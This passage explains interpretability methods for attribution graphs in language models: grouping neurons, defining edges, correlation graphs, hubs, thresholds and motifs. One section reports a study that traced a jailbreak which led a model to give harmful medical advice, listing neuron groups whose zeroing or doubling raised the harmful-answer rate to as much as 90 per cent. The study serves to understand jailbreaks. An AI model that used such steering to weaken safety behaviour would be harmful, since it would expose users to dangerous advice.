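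To test the groups, Arora and colleagues multiplied all the neuron activations in a group by a number between −4 and 4 and reran the model. For five of the six groups, they found a multiplier that changed the top answer in the expected way. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capital of a different state. Steering the "state" group left the top answer unchanged. Perhaps the model can get from Dallas to Texas without this group, or other neurons do the same job.

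They also steered a single "say a capital" neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, on all 50 questions in their dataset. With multipliers from 0 to 2, they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the examples. This is good evidence that the neuron helps turn a state into its capital. But as with the agreement task, these interventions change neurons rather than connections, so they provide little evidence about the edge weights.

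### Grouping neurons automatically

In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues replaced the manual sorting with an automatic method. It gives each neuron two profiles for every prompt. The input profile records how much of the neuron's activation comes from each token, and the output profile records how much the neuron contributes to each of the top next-token scores. For a pair of neurons, the method computes the cosine similarity of their input profiles, a, and of their output profiles, b. It sets negative values to zero and combines the two:

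similarity = 2ab / (a + b)

If two neurons read the same tokens but have different effects on the output, a might be 0.9 and b 0.1. Their combined similarity is then 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. The method averages this similarity over prompts, then uses a standard clustering algorithm to divide the neurons into groups. The researcher chooses the number of groups.

This grouping doesn't use the edges between neurons. The edges only determine which lines appear between the groups in the finished picture, which shows the 50 strongest. Changing the edge formula would therefore change the lines, but it wouldn't move any neuron to another group unless it also changed the profiles, which come from the same replacement model.

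Arora and colleagues used 64 groups for the state-capitals questions. The groups almost never combined neurons with entirely opposite effects on the output, but they were not sharply separated. Their silhouette score, which measures separation on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.19.

The next test zeroed each group's activations. On the Dallas question, the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5 per cent. Zeroing any of 22 of the 25 groups tested left that probability at 94 per cent or higher. The main exceptions were a group labelled "capital city first token", whose removal made "Texas" the top answer at 93.4 per cent, and one labelled "Dallas Texas", whose removal lowered "Austin" to 52.7 per cent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 per cent. Removing an inhibitory group raised "Austin" to 98.4 per cent.

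Only one group in 25 changed the top answer, compared with five in six in the manual study. This doesn't mean that the automatic groups are worse, because the manual study allowed multipliers as extreme as −4, which reverses a neuron's activation and makes it four times as large, while this test only switched neurons off. The automatic method also kept the unimportant groups that a person would have left out, many of which concern other states and their capitals.

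A group's importance also varied between questions. Removing the "state name bias" group lowered the probability of "Austin" by only 2.4 percentage points. On a question whose answer is Atlanta, the model tended to output "Georgia", and removing the same group was the only one of the 20 interventions that made "Atlanta" the most likely output.

### What the graph leaves out

Arora and colleagues hand-picked 12 neurons to exclude from the manual study. These neurons, in layers 2 to 23, appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many token positions. They are always active, so they didn't seem to reveal anything about a particular task.

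Leaving out always-active neurons makes the graph easier to read but changes its structure. Suppose one such neuron in a middle layer receives an edge from every earlier neuron and sends one to every later neuron. Every earlier neuron is then at most two steps from every later one. Without this hub, the shortest path from a "Dallas" neuron to a "say Austin" neuron might run through a "Texas" neuron and a "capital" neuron, which takes three steps. Removing hubs can therefore lengthen the shortest path between two neurons or leave no path at all. It also makes the graph look more modular, meaning easier to divide into groups with many internal edges and few edges between them.

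The excluded neurons still contribute to their targets, so the remaining edges no longer add up to each target's activation. Using an average baseline instead of removing neurons by hand would give very weak edges to neurons with nearly constant activations. A neuron that is always active but varies in activation would keep its edges, which is appropriate because the variation could carry information.

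ADAG also leaves the first token out of the input profiles. This is a special token that marks the beginning of the text in every prompt. Arora and colleagues exclude it because it received most of the input attribution of randomly chosen neurons in the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They suspect a link with attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a lot of attention regardless of their content.

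The first token can attend only to itself, so the model computes the same activations there for every prompt. Its contribution to a later neuron changes only with how much heads attend to it, or with changes further along the route. Queries and keys determine that attention, but when attention patterns are frozen, the edge weight attributes their effect to the first token. A strong edge from the first token may just mean that there was nothing relevant for a head to attend to elsewhere.

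Dropping the first token makes the profiles easier to tell apart. Suppose one neuron gets 6 units from the first token, 3 from "Dallas" and 1 from "state", while another gets 6, 1 and 3. Their cosine similarity is 0.91 with the first token and 0.60 without it. But a reader who sees only the shortened profile might conclude that "Dallas" accounts for 75 per cent of the first neuron's activation, when its real share is 30 per cent.

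Removing the first token from a graph would have a different effect from removing the 12 neurons. No other token can influence the first position, so deleting every node there would leave all paths from "Dallas" to the output intact. It would also remove edges into many later neurons, and possibly the largest hubs in the graph. Removing the 12 neurons could break paths from "Dallas" to the answer, because those neurons are also active at later positions.

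### Graphs built from correlations

Some researchers connect neurons whose activations rise and fall together. In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran texts of 256 to 1,024 tokens through a model and computed the correlation between every pair of coordinates in a layer's hidden state. Their nodes are these coordinates, rather than the MLP neurons used elsewhere in this discussion. In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) looked for sets of MLP outputs that are active together, but did not compute edges between them.

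The correlation graphs contain a lot of information about how well a model predicts a text. Zheng and colleagues trained small predictors to estimate this. For three small models, predictors that used the graph explained 85 to 91 per cent of the variance, compared with about 40 per cent for predictors that used the activations. Predictors that used only the strongest 1 per cent of the graph's edges still explained more than 60 per cent.

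They also found that nearly 40 of the 50 coordinates with the most connections on average were hubs on every text. Setting the best-connected 1 per cent of coordinates in a middle layer to zero lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test by 45 to 70 per cent, depending on the model. Removing random coordinates lowered it by less than 1 per cent.

These results show that the hubs matter, but not that the edges represent influence. Correlation has no direction and can't distinguish influence from a common cause. Suppose neuron S drives neurons B and C, which have no connection to each other. If B and C each also have independent noise with a quarter of S's variance, their correlation is 0.8. Keeping correlations above 0.7 then adds an edge between B and C, which turns two real connections into a triangle. Such false edges can make a graph look more clustered than the wiring is.

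None of the edges in Zheng and colleagues' graphs can represent influence. A transformer computes every coordinate of a layer's hidden state from the layers below, at the same position or earlier ones. When the text is given in advance, two coordinates in the same layer therefore can't affect each other, even at different tokens. Any correlation between them must come from shared causes in lower layers, the text itself, or chance.

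Correlation can also miss a strong influence. In an earlier example, source A had an activation close to 30 on every input and made the largest contribution to its target. Because its activation hardly varies, it would explain almost none of the variation in the target. A neuron that is always active at about the same level can therefore be a hub in a graph of contributions but not in a graph of correlations. One advantage of correlation is that rescaling a neuron changes at most the correlation's sign.

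The same problem arises when researchers correlate attributions with a model's behaviour. Arora and colleagues used ADAG to study a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to break its safety rules, in this case by giving harmful medical advice. They traced about 150 variants of the prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. They correlated each group's attribution with the rate of harmful answers across the variants, then set each group to zero or doubled it on the original prompt. Without these interventions, the original prompt produced harmful advice 28 per cent of the time.

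| Group | Correlation with harmful advice | Harmful when zeroed | Harmful when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |

The correlation correctly predicts the effect of steering for the first two groups but has the wrong sign for the next two. Removing "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful answers, although the correlation suggested that this group prevented them. Both zeroing and doubling the last group increased harmful answers, which no single sign could predict. There were only 50 answers per condition, and up to 21 per cent of the answers were incoherent, but the largest differences are too big to be noise.

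### Which neurons become hubs?

No published study appears to compare degree, modularity or small connection patterns in the same neuron graph under different edge definitions, but the formulas show which neurons each definition favours. In the following example, three sources connect to three targets, and the output changes by 0.1 per unit of activation in each of the first two targets and by 1 per unit in the third.

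| Source | Activation | Slopes to the three targets | Total Jacobian weight | Total contribution | Total flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.1 | 4, 4, 0 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Q | 20 | 0.3, 0.3, 0 | 0.6 | 12 | 1.2 |
| R | 4 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Each definition gives a different hub. With Jacobian weights, the hub is P, which has a long output vector or well-aligned targets but is barely active. P's weights would be the same if it were completely inactive. Jacobian hubs also depend on each neuron's arbitrary scale. With contribution weights, the hub is Q because it is very active, so always-active neurons like the 12 that Arora and colleagues excluded are likely to be hubs in these graphs. With attribution flow, the hub is R because R's target matters most to the output.

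The definitions disagree in the same way when we count edges instead of adding up their weights. With a threshold of 1, P keeps two Jacobian edges but no contribution edges, while Q keeps two contribution edges but no Jacobian edges. R keeps its single edge under all three definitions, and no other source keeps any flow edges.

In a complete frozen graph without biases, the flows into a neuron, including those from token embeddings, add up to its attribution to the output, and so do the flows out of it. Ranking neurons by their net flow is therefore the same as ranking them by attribution, and the edges add no information to the ranking. They are useful for finding where the flow comes from or how many separate routes it takes.

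Flow depends on the choice of output, so a flow hub for the score of "Austin" may not be a hub for the difference between the scores of "Austin" and "Texas". Jacobian and contribution hubs don't depend on that choice.

### Signs, shares and thresholds

Suppose three sources contribute +10, −9 and +1 to a target, so its activation is 2. Taking absolute values gives the inhibitory source 45 per cent of the total weight, almost as much as the 50 per cent for the strongest excitatory source. Keeping only positive edges removes the inhibitory source and gives the first source 91 per cent. Dividing by the target's activation gives shares of 500, −450 and 50 per cent. These three graphs would lead to different conclusions about how the target works, even though they come from the same edge weights.

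Dividing by the total incoming weight also changes which edges look strong. If one target has a single input of 0.01 and another has 100 inputs of 1 each, the first input gets a share of 100 per cent and the others get 1 per cent each. Under this rescaling, which Ameisen and colleagues use for pruning, every target has the same total incoming weight, so no target can be a hub by that measure. They avoid giving too much importance to weak targets by also tracking how much each target influences the output.

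A threshold favours influence concentrated in a few neurons over influence spread across many. If 100 neurons each contribute 1 per cent of an output, a threshold of 0.5 per cent keeps them all. If 1,000 neurons each contribute 0.1 per cent, the same threshold removes them all, and the graph is empty even though together they account for the whole output. Almost every gated neuron is at least slightly active, so a sparse graph may reflect the threshold as much as the model. The only way to find out is to test how well the selected circuit reproduces the model's behaviour.

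Edge thresholds have a similar effect on paths. Suppose a source connects to a target directly through an edge of weight 0.3, and also through an intermediate neuron by two edges of weight 2. A threshold of 0.5 removes the direct edge, so the shortest path has two steps instead of one. The intermediate neuron then appears necessary, although a weaker direct connection exists.

### Small patterns in large graphs

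Network scientists often describe a graph by counting patterns of three connected nodes, called motifs. In one motif, the feedforward loop, A influences C both directly and through B. The number of these loops depends heavily on whether edges measure direct or total effects.

In the earlier chain of ten neurons, each drives only the next, and we can suppose that the effect is always 0.5 per unit of activation.

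| Edge definition | Edges | Feedforward loops |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effects | 9 | 0 |
| Total effects above 0.2 | 17 | 8 |
| All total effects | 45 | 120 |

A total effect over two steps is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which passes the threshold of 0.2, while an effect over three steps is 0.125, which does not. The model is the same in all three rows, but a researcher who used total effects would find many loops in it when it has none.

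Ordinary motif counts also ignore signs, so a feedforward loop whose two routes cancel counts the same as one whose routes reinforce each other.

An informal, unreviewed analysis counted motifs in 99 Neuronpedia attribution graphs, whose nodes are learned features. It compared each graph with 1,000 randomly rewired versions that kept the number of edges into and out of every node. In all 99 graphs, feedforward loops were more common than in the rewired versions. This fits the structure of a transformer, where the residual stream lets a feature influence later layers both directly and through features in between.

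However, the comparison seems flawed. The rewired edges were supposed to point only from earlier layers to later ones, as in the real graphs, so neither set of graphs should contain pairs of nodes with edges in both directions. Yet the analysis found that such pairs were much rarer in the real graphs. Some rewired edges therefore probably pointed backward, which would exaggerate the excess of feedforward loops in the real graphs. Three nodes that are all connected to each other always form a feedforward loop if every edge points forward, but if the directions are random, two of the eight possible arrangements are cycles instead.

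As a control, the analysis rescaled the motif scores, which removed their strong correlation with the number of edges. As another, it compared graphs from two kinds of transcoder on 21 prompts. Feedforward loops were the most over-represented pattern in every graph from transcoders that write to a single layer. With cross-layer transcoders, simple chains were the most over-represented in 13 of the 21 graphs. This comparison changes the nodes as well as the edges, so it can't isolate the effect of the edge weights.

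The closest test of the edges themselves varied the pruning threshold on one graph. The cosine similarity between the resulting motif profiles ranged from 0.84 to 0.99 and was lowest between very different thresholds. Graphs of the same prompt in three different models had similarities of 0.86 to 0.91, so changing the threshold could alter a graph's motif profile about as much as changing the model.
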